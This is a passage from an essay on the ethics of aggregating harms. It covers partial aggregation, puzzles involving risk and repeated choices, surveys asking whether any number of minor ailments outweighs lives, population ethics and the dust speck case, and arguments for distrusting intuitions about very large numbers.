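Each option loses to one of the others. Voorhoeve denies that this violates transitivity, though it seems to, using an argument from the philosopher John Broome. Two options are the same only if they share every feature that matters morally. Curing a million minor ailments while someone dies is disrespectful to that person, but it isn't disrespectful to anybody when the alternative was to cure a thousand moderate ailments. So the option in the second row differs from the one in the third, and the table is consistent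 with transitivity.

Tomlin finds this kind of reply convincing, because even utilitarians need it. Suppose you can give a prize to one of three candidates, and everyone else would be happier if Ann won than if Bob did, and happier if Bob won than if Carl did. But if Carl lost to Ann in particular, his misery would outweigh the others' extra happiness. A utilitarian should then choose Ann over Bob, Bob over Carl and Carl over Ann. Hardly anyone would call this irrational, since giving Ann the prize does more harm when Carl is the loser.

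The two cases aren't quite parallel, though. Everyone can agree that Carl's misery makes a difference, but people who think that enough minor ailments outweigh a life won't agree that curing the ailments instead is disrespectful, since that is more or less what the two sides dispute. Voorhoeve's defence makes the rule consistent but doesn't give these people a reason to accept it.

If all three options are available at once, the minor ailments don't count because they aren't relevant to a death, so you should cure the moderate ones. If nobody had been dying, you should have helped the million people with minor ailments instead of the thousand with moderate ones. The presence of a dying person whom you don't save therefore changes which of the other groups you should help. Kamm and Voorhoeve again appeal to respect, arguing that you may let someone die to help other people only if their claims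 are relevant to hers.

Someone whose sense of harm levelled off as numbers grew would never choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because each option would have the same value for her whatever the alternative. Voorhoeve suggests checking people's answers for this pattern to test whether they follow a principle like his.

Partial aggregation also runs into difficulty when the same person makes several choices in a row. The philosopher Joe Horton argues that it gives unacceptable results in cases that combine repeated decisions with risk. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu argues that the problem arises even without risk, and that the mistake is in Horton's assumptions about how choices at different times should fit together.

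### One mild claim against a billion

In the examples so far, everyone in a group has faced the same harm. Voorhoeve says that his rule, as stated, doesn't cover groups in which people's claims differ in strength. Tomlin thinks it must cover them, because patients with the same condition are rarely affected equally, and a rule that applied only to uniform groups would have little practical use.

Clause 4 compares each claim with "the strongest competing claim". Tomlin first reads this as the strongest claim on the other side. His cases involve death, severe impairment and mild impairment. Neighbouring harms on this list are relevant to each other, but mild impairment is not relevant to death. Strengths of 995, 100 and 11 illustrate this pattern, with the cut-off still at a twentieth.

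You can save either group A, one dying person, or group B, ten people facing severe impairment. B wins narrowly, by 1,000 to 995. Then one person facing mild impairment joins A, and a billion such people join B. The new claim in A competes with nothing worse than severe impairment, so it is relevant and raises A's total to 1,006. Each new claim in B competes with a death, so it is irrelevant. B's total stays at 1,000, and you should now save A.

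Nearly everyone will find this result absurd, and respect can't explain it. You were already going to let the dying person die to save the ten. That was not disrespectful to her, and it is hard to see how saving a billion more people as well would make it disrespectful. The person with the mild impairment can't complain of disrespect when a billion people have the same claim as hers. Tomlin thinks the rule goes wrong by giving different weight to equal claims.

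Comparing every claim with the strongest claim on either side ensures that equal claims are either all relevant or all irrelevant. Tomlin objects that, on this reading, adding a person with a very strong claim to a group can make the group less worth saving. Suppose a lifeboat crew can reach either a hundred people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. They set off for the hundred, whose claims total 1,100 against 1,000 for the ten. On the way they learn that someone with the hundred is dying. The mild impairments are now too weak to count beside a death, so the larger group's total falls to 995, the weight of the dying person's claim alone, and the crew should turn back for the ten.

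Tomlin considers other readings, but each fails in some cases. On one of them, a claim is also relevant if it is at least as strong as some other relevant claim. Suppose we can either save one dying woman or spare a million people a mild impairment. We save her, since their claims are irrelevant. But if a man facing the same mild impairment is added to her side, his claim is relevant to the equal claims on the other side, and this makes theirs relevant too. Their claims together then outweigh the two on her side, so adding him causes her to die.

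He fears that no reading will work. If only claims on the other side can make a claim irrelevant, equal claims will sometimes get unequal treatment. If one standard applies to everybody, adding someone to a group can count against the group.

### Matching claims in sequence

Tadros's solution is to make irrelevance local. A claim that competes with a much stronger one can't count against it, but can still count against other claims. Voorhoeve's rule makes irrelevance global, which excludes the weaker claim from the decision altogether. Later writers, including Tomlin himself, developed Tadros's idea into a procedure for matching claims in sequence. You begin with the strongest claims and cancel them against competing claims that are relevant to them. The strongest claims left over determine which claims are relevant in the next round, and you continue until only one side has claims left.

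This gives sensible answers in both of Tomlin's main cases. In the case with a billion people, the death and the ten severe impairments roughly cancel out, leaving one mild claim against a billion, so you save the billion and the ten. In the lifeboat case, the same claims cancel out, and the hundred mild impairments easily outweigh what remains on the other side. When a death competes only with migraines, the migraines aren't relevant to it, so you still save the life.

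But local relevance gives what many people consider the wrong answer in a case of Kamm's. You have enough medicine to save either of two people, Alice or Beth, from a fatal illness. If you save Beth, there will be a little left over to cure Colin's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat is too trivial to affect which of them lives, so Alice and Beth should get equal chances, such as by a coin toss. Global relevance allows this, because Colin's claim competes with Alice's claim to her life and is too small by comparison to count. Under local relevance, you match claims in sequence, so the two lives cancel out, the sore throat is the only claim left, and you should save Beth without tossing a coin.

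Alice then loses a 50% chance of survival so that Colin's sore throat can be cured. Someone who refuses to weigh any number of migraines against a life will probably find that hard to accept. A defender could say that Alice has no right to an even chance when saving Beth does slightly more good. But someone who favours full aggregation would give the same justification, and using it makes the refusal to count migraines look less principled.

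Van Gils, who helped to develop the procedure, identifies two ambiguities in it. One is how to treat a partial claim left over after the two sides are compared. Ten severe impairments, each with a strength of 100, outweigh a death by 5. A headache with a strength of 1 is irrelevant if you treat that remainder as a whole claim of 100, but it counts if you treat the remainder as a claim of 5.

The other concerns which claims to match. Suppose a death outweighs a million mild impairments and, in a separate choice, ten severe impairments narrowly outweigh a death. Now put the winners, a death and the ten severe impairments, on one side, and the losers, the million mild impairments and the other death, on the other. If you cancel the two deaths, the million mild impairments outweigh the ten severe ones, so the two groups that each lost now win together. If you instead cancel the losers' death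 against the ten severe impairments, the million mild impairments don't count against the remaining death, and the original winners win again.

Horton has argued that defenders of partial aggregation face a fatal dilemma, which Hart describes in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Some versions of the view let a losing group overtake a winning one even when it gains fewer and weaker claims than the winner does, much as in Tomlin's case of the billion. Other versions let two losing groups combine to beat two winning ones. Hart agrees that the first result would be devastating but thinks defenders can avoid it. They can't avoid the second, but Hart thinks they can accept it.

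Another approach is to stop adding up claims. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, argues that the people affected by a rescue have a right to a say in it, so you should do whatever they would decide by majority vote. If they all vote to be saved themselves, you save the larger group, but only because each person has an equal vote. If people with headaches would rather you saved a dying person, you have no reason to help them instead. Henning thinks this also explains why numbers matter only when harms are close in size. The rule needs some limit on what people may vote for or who may vote, since two selfish people with headaches could otherwise outvote one who is dying.

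### When nobody knows who will be harmed

In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (2024), Kowalczyk returns to uniform groups and adds uncertainty. Suppose your ship carries medicine for people on three islands. Without it, the only person on island A will die, each of the 1,000 people on B will lose an arm, and each of the 1,000,000 people on C will lose a finger. Losing an arm is close enough to dying to be relevant, and losing a finger is close enough to losing an arm, but not to dying. As with the ailments, you should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

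Fog then hides your position. You are equally likely to be in any of three places. From each place you can reach only two islands, and people on the farther one will suffer a stressful delay before you arrive.

| Nearer island | Farther island | Where partial aggregation sends you |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B, the farther one |
| B | C | C, the farther one |
| C | A | A, the farther one |

Wherever you are, you should go to the farther island, so it seems you can set off for it now, without waiting for the fog to lift. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever policy you follow, and heading for the farther island only adds a delay, so all 1,001,001 islanders would vote for you to head for the nearer one.

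A defender of partial aggregation therefore has to reject one of two very plausible principles. One is that if you should do something whichever way an uncertainty turns out, you should do it before you find out. The other is that you shouldn't choose an option that gives everyone worse prospects than another available option. Voorhoeve's point that an option differs depending on its alternatives doesn't help much here, because it makes the circle consistent but still leaves the islanders waiting longer with no better chance of rescue. Unlike the argument about specks and a tiny chance of torture, this puzzle doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to take risks, because each islander has the same chance of rescue either way.

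Kowalczyk shows that the choice between these principles depends on when you apply the rule. On the ex ante version, you work out each person's expected loss and then ask which losses are relevant, so you go to the nearer island. On the ex post version, you ask which losses are relevant in each possible situation and then average over the situations, so you go to the farther one.

Francis, in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024), rejects the standard versions of both approaches. Against the ex ante version, he imagines a lottery that will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. You can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker's risk is one in ten thousand. On the ex ante version, her expected loss is too small beside Ted's to count, so you would have to save Ted and let the 800 die.

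He argues against the ex post version by imagining a lottery with a hundred million tickets. Ninety-nine million people hold one ticket each, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. You can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. Somebody will almost certainly die, so on the ex post version the fingers don't count. But if only one person, Bill, is entered, with a single ticket, his risk of death is one in a hundred million. People accept larger risks whenever they get into a car, so here the fingers surely do count. Each person in the full lottery runs the same risk as Bill, so if his claim isn't strong enough to exclude the fingers, nobody else's is either. The ex post version can exclude them only by combining different people's risks, but partial aggregation was supposed to decide relevance by comparing people one at a time.

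Francis's own view gives each claim two strengths instead of one. The person's expected loss determines how much her claim adds to the total and its power to make other claims irrelevant. The worst that could happen to her determines whether her own claim stays relevant. Suppose you can either spare eight million New Yorkers a one-in-ten-thousand chance that they will all die, or save a hundred Texans from certain death. Each New Yorker might die, so her claim stays relevant, and together the New Yorkers have an expected 800 deaths at stake against the Texans' 100, so on this view you should help the New Yorkers.

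His view also means that you should let one Californian die, to be chosen at random from the whole state, if this would prevent enough migraines elsewhere. No particular Californian is at much risk, so none has a claim strong enough to make the migraines irrelevant. Horton finds it bizarre to accept this while refusing to let someone you can identify die to prevent migraines, however many there are.

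Francis replies that people do see a difference. He estimates very roughly that pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. The entertainment is trivial compared with a death, yet it is far from obvious that we should stop making the systems. It would be much more plausible that we should stop if making them leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year. This shows that our reactions depend on whether we know who will die. But that may be only because deaths from pollution are hard to picture, and if so, these reactions are poor support for a principle.

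Yudkowsky didn't say how the person to be tortured is chosen. If she is a particular person, Francis's view implies that you should spare her. If a lottery will pick her from among the 3^^^3 people who would otherwise get the specks, each of them has only a minute risk of torture, so the specks stay relevant and the view implies that you should choose the torture. Anyone who objects to the torture because of what the victim will go through is unlikely to accept that the choice depends on how she is selected, since she suffers for fifty years either way.

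### The two judgements without the rule

People can be right about particular cases without being able to state a rule that covers them. Tomlin's cases show how hard it is to write such a rule for groups whose members face harms of different sizes. Someone can prefer saving a life to preventing any number of migraines and not know what to do when a billion mild impairments are added to ten severe ones. She can still answer Yudkowsky's dust speck question, because everyone on the same side of that case faces the same harm. If the torture victim is a particular person, Voorhoeve's rule, local relevance and Francis's view all imply that she should choose the specks.

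Kowalczyk's puzzle is harder to dismiss, because it needs only three judgements about uniform groups and some fog. Matching claims in sequence doesn't help, because it gives the same three answers. Anyone who accepts every small step of the spectrum argument, but still thinks you should spare the one person from torture, has a much longer circle of judgements of the same kind. You could build a version of the puzzle from that circle, with an island for each step. To avoid the puzzle, they have to reject one of the steps, one of Kowalczyk's two principles, or their judgement about torture.

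Full aggregation avoids these puzzles by giving up the judgement about migraines. How strongly the puzzles count against that judgement depends on whether you are more confident of it or of the principles it conflicts with. The principle that you shouldn't make everyone's prospects worse is very hard to give up when all 1,001,001 islanders would vote the same way. But many people would also keep the judgement about migraines even after seeing the puzzles, and none of the puzzles explains why they hold it.

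## What surveys find about many small harms and very large populations

Oregon's 1990 ranking of medical treatments gave the public a rare chance to react to full aggregation in practice. The state commission measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health, or a longer period in worse health that the person living it values equally. If the state had funded treatments in order of cost per QALY, lowest first, until the Medicaid budget ran out, it might have paid to cap teeth and left people to die of appendicitis.

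The public outcry that helped to defeat the ranking doesn't show what people objected to. They may have thought that the commission gave too little weight to patients facing death, in which case a heavier weight would have satisfied them. A Norwegian committee has since proposed that a QALY for someone with a large health burden count three times as much as a QALY for someone with a small one. In an example from Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), an ailment costs an otherwise healthy person a thousandth of a QALY every year from the age of 20 to 80. If all QALYs count equally, curing 1,000 such people matters as much as saving a 20-year-old who would live in good health to 80, but with the Norwegian weights it takes 3,000 cures to matter as much.

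Or people may have thought that no number of capped teeth could justify letting someone die. To find out, researchers have to ask them whether any number would be enough.

### Early surveys

In 1996 Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 university students how many people with a lesser condition they would have to cure to "equal the benefit" of saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. The lesser condition was either a small cyst on the hand that occasionally hurt a little or a benign brain tumour that caused frequent and often debilitating headaches. For the cyst, 40.5% answered "no number" or "infinity", compared with 4.8% for the tumour.

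Voorhoeve calculates from these figures that 15 of the 42 students (35.7%) gave answers that fit partial aggregation, since they thought that some number of tumours, but no number of cysts, could match ten lives. He assumes that everyone who refused to give a number for tumours also refused for cysts, which seems safe, but the sample is small.

Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas (1998) asked 83 Spanish students to choose between a programme that would save ten newborn babies and one that would treat a very large number of people, "e.g. 100,000", for something less serious than death. Most students preferred to save the babies if the larger group had moderate pain that didn't interfere with their ordinary activities. Most preferred to treat the larger group if its members were much worse off. At least one student must have given both answers, since two majorities of the same group always overlap,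 but the researchers published only the majority's answer to each question, so the exact number is unknown. The use of newborns also complicates the result, since some people think that a newborn has a weaker claim to life than a teenager or an adult.

Laura Damschroder and colleagues (2007) questioned 827 people chosen to resemble the US population. About 40% would always cure ten people of quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) rather than cure any number of people, up to a million, of paralysis in one foot. When the alternative was to cure up to a million people of paraplegia, only about 7% would always cure the ten. Voorhoeve derived both figures from the researchers' published odds ratios.

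The researchers then asked everyone who had favoured the ten whether any number of people in the world would change their minds, and 59% said no. If this share was the same in both comparisons, 19.5% of the whole sample gave answers that fit partial aggregation. Voorhoeve treats this figure as a minimum, because losing the use of a foot is a serious harm. Someone who would let a billion paralysed feet outweigh ten cases of quadriplegia might still say that no number of cysts could.

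Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2015) asked 642 British and Norwegian students about money instead of health. The question was whether it would be a good idea for every rich person, however many there are, to lose £1 if one poor person's income rose enough. A third of the students said it would, but also rejected the rule that the worst off must always come first.

These students may not have been refusing to add up small harms. Some may have thought there was no harm to add, since a rich person wouldn't notice losing £1. Others may object to taking money from people for any purpose. The question also doesn't fix how much the poor person gains. Someone who accepts full aggregation could consistently approve of taking £1 each from a million rich people to give a poor person a billion.

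### What a doctor should choose

Kneer and Viehoff used four conditions from Ubel's survey, including the cyst and the brain tumour, in a scenario where Dr Smith runs a hospital in a remote area and can afford one new operating room. The room can be used to treat either ten patients with appendicitis every three months or a larger number with a less serious condition. Participants either typed in the number of patients at which Dr Smith should switch to the larger group or ticked a statement that no number was high enough. Kneer and Viehoff recruited 127 Americans online and kept the 77 who passed checks on attention and comprehension.

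Of these, 94% said that no number of cysts could outweigh the ten cases of appendicitis, 82% said the same of chronic knee damage, and 68% said the same of brain tumours. Most people also refused to give a number in comparisons where nobody would die. For example, 86% said that no number of cysts could outweigh ten damaged knees, and 56% said that no number of damaged knees could outweigh ten brain tumours.

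Of the participants, 58% refused to give a number in some of the six comparisons but not others, 39% refused in all six, and 3%, or two people, always gave a number. Kneer and Viehoff describe the 58% as partial aggregators, but Voorhoeve used a narrower test for Ubel's students. He counted students as partial aggregators only if they would let enough brain tumours match ten lives, and two-thirds of Kneer and Viehoff's participants would not. The 58% also includes anyone who refused five times and gave a number once.

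Kneer and Viehoff found that women and older people refused slightly more often. People who enjoy thinking hard were no less likely to refuse than anyone else, and the researchers found no effect of education or experience with philosophy.

Their next experiment tested whether people think a trivial benefit should break a tie between two lives, as in Kamm's case of the sore throat. Sally reaches a fork in a jungle path. A king cobra has bitten Ms Smith, on the left, and Ms Jones, on the right, and Sally has enough antidote for only one of them. Ms Jones's husband is with her and has a mild headache that will pass in half an hour, and Sally also has an aspirin. In another version, a mosquito has infected Mr Jones with a disease that will give him a mild headache about once a week unless Sally treats it now. Each of the 109 participants read one version.

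When the headache would last half an hour, 55% said that Sally should toss a coin to decide which woman to save. Only 22% said so when Mr Jones faced weekly headaches, while 67% said that Sally should save Ms Jones and treat her husband.

Kneer and Viehoff count the first of these results against local relevance, on which Sally should save Ms Jones without tossing a coin. But the result for weekly headaches is hard to reconcile with global relevance, on which Sally should still toss a coin unless a mild weekly headache is close enough to death to count. It is hard to see why it would be if a cyst that hurts about once a month is not. A simpler explanation fits both versions. People may think that giving two dying women an equal chance matters more than sparing one man half an hour of headache, but less than sparing him years of headaches. Someone who accepts full aggregation could agree if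 she also cares about fairness.

The last experiment concerned Voorhoeve's proposal that the line depends on how far people may favour themselves. If people's judgements follow this pattern, those who think severed fingers don't count against a death should also think you must give up a finger to save someone's life.

Kneer and Viehoff first told 138 people about a hospital near a sawmill, where Dr Smith can either treat many more severed fingers or save one patient with a head injury every three months. About 66% said that Dr Smith should save the patient, however many fingers were at stake. The participants then imagined that only they could save Jones from a burning building. They chose the most serious harm they would have a duty to accept to save him, on a scale from nothing to anything short of death. Of those who had favored the patient regardless of the number of fingers, 41% chose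 something less serious than losing a finger. They apparently think that a life outweighs any number of other people's fingers, but that they have no duty to lose one of their own to save a life.

The answers were slightly related in the way Voorhoeve's view predicts. Among people willing to add up the fingers, about 60% thought they could keep their own, and the difference between 41% and 60% is statistically significant. But across the whole scale the correlation was only 0.16 and not quite statistically significant, so judgements about what you owe a stranger poorly predict judgements about Dr Smith. As Kneer and Viehoff point out, this can't refute Voorhoeve, because he is explaining which judgements are correct. But it makes it less likely that most people reach their own judgements in the way he describes.

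### People who would not rank death above paralysis

Luptakova and Voorhoeve wanted a larger and more representative sample than most earlier surveys had. They recruited British adults online and asked them about three conditions: a toenail fungus that causes mild itching, paraplegia, and an autoimmune disorder that kills people about two and a half years after the first symptoms. They analysed the answers of 389 people and excluded 57 others, nearly all because they didn't put the conditions in the intended order of severity.

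Participants advised the director of a health system that could fund only one of two programmes. One would cure 100 people of a fatal disorder, and the other would cure the same number of a less serious one. Participants could choose either programme or give both equal priority. Those who chose to save lives were then asked how many people the other programme would have to cure to be an equally good choice. They could give a number up to the population the health system covered, say that some number would be enough but they didn't know which, or say that no number would be enough.

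Among participants, 71% said no number of people with toenail fungus would be enough to outweigh saving lives, but only 13% said the same of paraplegia. A third gave answers that fit partial aggregation, 12% put lives first in both comparisons, and 12% accepted that some number would be enough in both.

The remaining 44% gave answers that fit none of these views, mostly because they gave equal priority to curing 100 people of paraplegia and curing 100 of the fatal disorder. These percentages allow for people who rated the two conditions within ten points of each other on a 100-point scale and so had some reason to treat them alike. Without this allowance, the share whose answers fit partial aggregation falls to 25%, and the share for full aggregation falls to 10%.

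Luptakova and Voorhoeve had not expected so many people to give this answer, since hardly any philosopher or health official disputes that preventing death should take priority over preventing a lesser harm when the numbers are equal. The philosopher John Taurek gave one possible defence in 1977, when he argued that a bystander may take the point of view of anyone affected, including someone who would save her own legs before a stranger's life. Some participants may just have disliked choosing. In Damschroder's research, people were more likely to give equal priority if the idea of rationing outraged them or they were bad with numbers.

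Under a Dutch rule, treating an illness that deprives a person of less than a tenth of a QALY a year has no claim on public money that could pay for life-saving treatment. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that their findings support the Dutch view that the public favours this rule, if people in the two countries think alike. The 71% who rejected any number of cases of toenail fungus are better evidence for this than the 33% who were partial aggregators, because people can support the rule without having a consistent view about paraplegia.

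### Why the shares differ

In each of the health surveys, refusals were more common when the lesser harm was milder. But the share of people who held each view varied widely between surveys.

| Survey | "No number" in some comparisons only | "No number" in every comparison | Some number in every comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues | 35.7% | 4.8% | 59.5% |
| Damschroder and colleagues | 19.5% | 4.1% | 76.4% |
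| Kneer and Viehoff | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | 33% | 12% | 12% |

Both surveys covered much the same cysts and tumours, but 59.5% of Ubel's students always gave a number, compared with 3% of Kneer and Viehoff's participants. The wording probably explains much of this difference. Ubel asked how many cures would bring an equal benefit, while Kneer and Viehoff asked what Dr Smith should choose. Someone can consistently believe that curing a billion cysts would do more good in total than saving ten lives, and that it would still be wrong to let the ten people die. Damschroder's team compared the two wordings and found that people were far more likely to answer "no number" when asked to choose.

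This matters for the dust speck case because Yudkowsky asked which outcome you would choose, while the spectrum argument is about which outcome is worse. If people answer these questions differently, then even if most chose to spare the one person from torture, that wouldn't show that they think the torture is worse than the specks. Most of Ubel's students accepted that treating enough cysts could match the benefit of saving ten lives, but some might still have told Dr Smith to save the ten.

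Wording also affects how many people refuse to rank two groups of the same size. In Damschroder's research, 43% gave both groups equal priority when asked which would benefit more, but 12% did so when reminded that the group they didn't choose would go untreated. Among people judging the decision from outside, 32% gave the groups equal priority, compared with 21% of people who imagined making it.

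Luptakova and Voorhoeve also tested whether people simply defend whatever their health system already does. They told some participants that the system treated only the fatal disorder, others that it treated only the milder conditions, and the rest that it treated none of them. People told that it treated the fatal disorder were somewhat more likely to say "no number", but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, health and other characteristics.

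Some surveys cap the numbers. Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas suggested 100,000, and Damschroder's team first stopped at a million. When Damschroder's team raised the limit to everyone in the world, about two-fifths of the people who had always favoured the ten no longer ruled out switching. So someone who refuses to switch for a million people might still switch for a larger number.

The samples also add uncertainty. With 77 participants, chance could move Kneer and Viehoff's figure of 58% by about eleven percentage points in either direction, and with 42 it could move Ubel's 35.7% by about fourteen. Students and paid online survey takers may also differ from everyone else. But sampling error can't explain the difference between 3% and 59.5%.

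It is also hard to know how settled these views are. Voorhoeve notes that people often gave inconsistent answers in the earlier surveys, which asked unfamiliar questions and left little time to think. The British survey took about six minutes on average. Answering "no number" is also easier than working out how many itchy toenails equal a hundred lives. A survey that records only the answer can't distinguish people who choose it on principle from those who just find any particular number absurd.

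### Happy and unhappy civilisations

Philosophers who study population ethics ask how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. In 1984, Derek Parfit raised a problem in this field that resembles the dust speck case. If you judge a population by its total happiness, then for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Tiny amounts of happiness add up to outweigh many excellent lives, just as tiny harms add up to outweigh a torture in the dust speck case.

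*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on how people judge whole populations. In one, 789 Americans compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation. In each pair, everyone was equally happy or everyone was equally unhappy, but one civilisation had ten times as many people. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (a strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (a strong preference for the larger).

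| Sizes compared | Happy people | Unhappy people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

When the civilisations' people were happy, participants' preference for the larger one shrank as the numbers grew, and it had reversed by the time they compared one billion people with ten billion. Several participants still worried about crowding, though the instructions had ruled it out. When the people were unhappy, the preference for the smaller civilisation became stronger as the numbers grew. People can keep caring about how many suffer well into the billions, at least when they see the two numbers side by side, so the results don't seem to reflect a general inability to respond to large numbers.

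They responded much less to numbers when severity changed too. In another experiment, 461 people compared a civilisation of 1,000 with a much larger one whose members were less happy or less unhappy. Wellbeing ran from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable). Caviola and colleagues asked half to follow their first reaction and half to think long and hard. In the table, scores above 4 favour the civilisation with the better total wellbeing, and scores below 4 favour the one with the better average.

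| Larger civilisation, compared with 1,000 people at +100 or −100 | Happy, quick | Happy, reflective | Unhappy, quick | Unhappy, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

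The columns for unhappy people are the closest thing in these surveys to a test of Replacement, the first premise of the spectrum argument. When suffering was 10% less intense but affected 100 times as many people, participants on average judged the larger civilisation slightly worse. When suffering was half as intense but affected a million times as many people, their average answer was almost exactly at the midpoint, even though the total suffering (people multiplied by intensity) was 500,000 times as great.

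Reflection moved every average towards the better total, but only by 0.07 to 0.70 of a point on a seven-point scale, and most averages stayed on the same side of the midpoint. Nobody gave the participants an argument or pointed out an inconsistency in their answers, so the experiment doesn't show what longer reflection would do.

It is also unclear whether participants who favoured the better average were refusing on principle to add up suffering. In a separate experiment, 825 people compared 4,000 people at level 60 with 6,000 at level 40. Only 47% recognised, when asked, that the totals were the same. A level of 90 is easy to judge on a scale that stops at 100, but a total of nine million means little to most people. Many participants may have looked at how people in each civilisation were faring and paid little attention to how many there were.

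Judging by the average can also favour adding people who suffer. A further 482 people compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one that had the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. They tended to prefer the larger one, which has a better average but a thousand more people in agony. Yet when the researchers asked in general terms whether it is good for unhappy people to come into existence in such a case, participants tended to say it is bad. In this experiment, instructions to reflect reduced the preference for better averages when the civilisations were happy, but made no statistically significant difference when they were unhappy.

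Caviola and colleagues did not test the repugnant conclusion. The least happy people in any of their much larger populations were at +50, which is a good life, not one barely worth living. They infer that people would prefer a small population at +100 to an enormous one at +1, because increasing the number at +50 from 100,000 to a billion made almost no difference. This is a reasonable guess, but a direct test might be hard to interpret. About a quarter of the people recruited for the +50 experiment misunderstood level 0, and most of those thought it meant extreme unhappiness. Anyone who made this mistake would probably take +1 to be a terrible life. The researchers excluded them.

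Caviola and colleagues summarise an earlier survey in which the economist Dean Spears asked participants to compare a population of ten billion people with one of "many more". If everyone's life was excellent, 46% thought the larger population was better, and if everyone's life was good, 35% did. If everyone's life was bad, 69% thought the smaller population was better. Some participants again mentioned overpopulation in their comments.

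### How far this is from 3^^^3 specks

The largest population that Caviola and colleagues described had ten billion members. Multiplying ten people by ten nine times gives ten billion. Reaching even a tower of four 3s (3^(3^(3^3))) would take about 3.6 trillion more multiplications by ten.

Taken literally, the answer "no number" covers 3^^^3, but probably few people who gave it were thinking of a population larger than that of a country or the world. Luptakova and Voorhoeve told their participants that toenail fungus affects about 15% of adults, which suggests a limit of several million patients in Britain. These participants were also deciding whom to help with a fixed budget, whereas in the dust speck case nobody is ill to begin with and one option is to have someone tortured.

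The harms in these surveys are closer to a dust speck than the numbers of people are to 3^^^3. An occasionally painful cyst and an itchy toenail are minor, though both are worse than a single blink. Since more people refused to give a number as the lesser harm became slighter, even more would probably refuse if it were a speck of dust. Larger numbers may have the opposite effect, as they did for the people in Damschroder's survey who favoured ten quadriplegics over a million others but not over everyone in the world. The dust speck case combines a slighter harm with a larger number, and we can't tell from the surveys which change would affect people's answers more.

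## Whether refusing to add tiny harms is an error, a principle or a gap in our values

A survey can show how many people say that no number of trivial harms could outweigh a terrible one, but not why they say it. They may have misjudged the number, they may be following a principle, or their values may leave the question open. Philosophers have mostly tried to tell these explanations apart by argument, though some of the arguments also suggest experiments.

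### Distrusting intuitions about very large numbers

In *Weighing Lives*, Broome (2004) makes the best-known argument that refusing to add tiny harms is an error. Even excellent philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, he writes, so they shouldn't expect their intuitions about so many to be true. He compares morality with building bridges. People who bridged streams with logs could judge a log by eye, because they had long experience with wood. When they began to span broad rivers with steel and concrete, they had to calculate instead, and the cables of a suspension bridge still look too thin to hold it up. Broome thinks the morality we learned by dealing with a few people at a time is a starting point, but that we need a theory to extend it to vast numbers.

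Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, calls people who argue this way "large number sceptics" and counts J. M. E. McTaggart (1927) among them. Kneer and Viehoff add Parfit, although he named the repugnant conclusion.

Broome himself points out that the comparison with bridges fails in one way, because a bridge falls down if the engineer gets her sums wrong, but no such event exposes a mistaken moral theory. He concludes that we depend on theory even more than engineers do and must take exceptional care over it. But engineers trust their theory about long bridges partly because long bridges have stayed up, and no theory about 3^^^3 people has been tested in that way. The support for such a theory comes from ordinary cases, where theories that disagree about the specks mostly agree.

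Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, uses a joke to illustrate the trouble people have imagining large numbers. A man panics on hearing that the sun will burn out in five billion years, then calms down when the astronomer repeats the figure, because he thought it was five million. When we imagine two huge populations, our feelings depend heavily on how well off the people are and very little on how many there are. We would react this way whether or not the numbers mattered, so Huemer argues that our reaction isn't evidence of whether they do.

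Huemer also thinks that people underestimate how small quantities build up. If a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick were folded in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. In a 1978 study, people were more willing to wear seat belts after hearing their lifetime risk of injury than after hearing the risk of a single trip. Huemer regards the belief that no amount of headache relief is worth a life as an extreme case of the same mistake.

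The two sides disagree about whether harms to separate people add up the way the risks of separate trips do. Nobody disputes that those risks accumulate, or that a sheet of paper doubles in thickness with every fold. The folding example shows that people multiply badly, but it doesn't show that they ought to multiply harms across separate people.

The sceptics' argument, like Elster's condition that we properly imagine a case, counts against both reactions to the specks. We would still need an argument that the specks are worse.

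### What a debunking explanation has to show

To debunk the refusal, you have to identify a process that actually leads people to answer "no number" and show that it would do so even if that answer were false. Huemer's point about ignoring numbers addresses the second requirement, but Voorhoeve doubts that anyone has met the first.

He starts from a suggestion by Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll that we may not feel much difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. That alone doesn't explain why many of Ubel's students thought that curing some number of brain tumours could match saving ten lives, but that curing any number of cysts could not. To explain this, the felt value of curing cysts must also have a ceiling below the felt value of saving ten lives, while the ceiling for tumours must be above it.

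Research on number sense doesn't supply these ceilings, because it suggests that people without much schooling place numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, and a logarithm grows without limit. Kindergarten children, and members of Amazonian tribes with no formal education, put 3 in the middle of a line from 0 to 10. Fourth-graders put it three tenths of the way along, so educated adults may not compress numbers like this. Voorhoeve adds that someone would still have to connect how people place numbers on a line with how they value that many lives.

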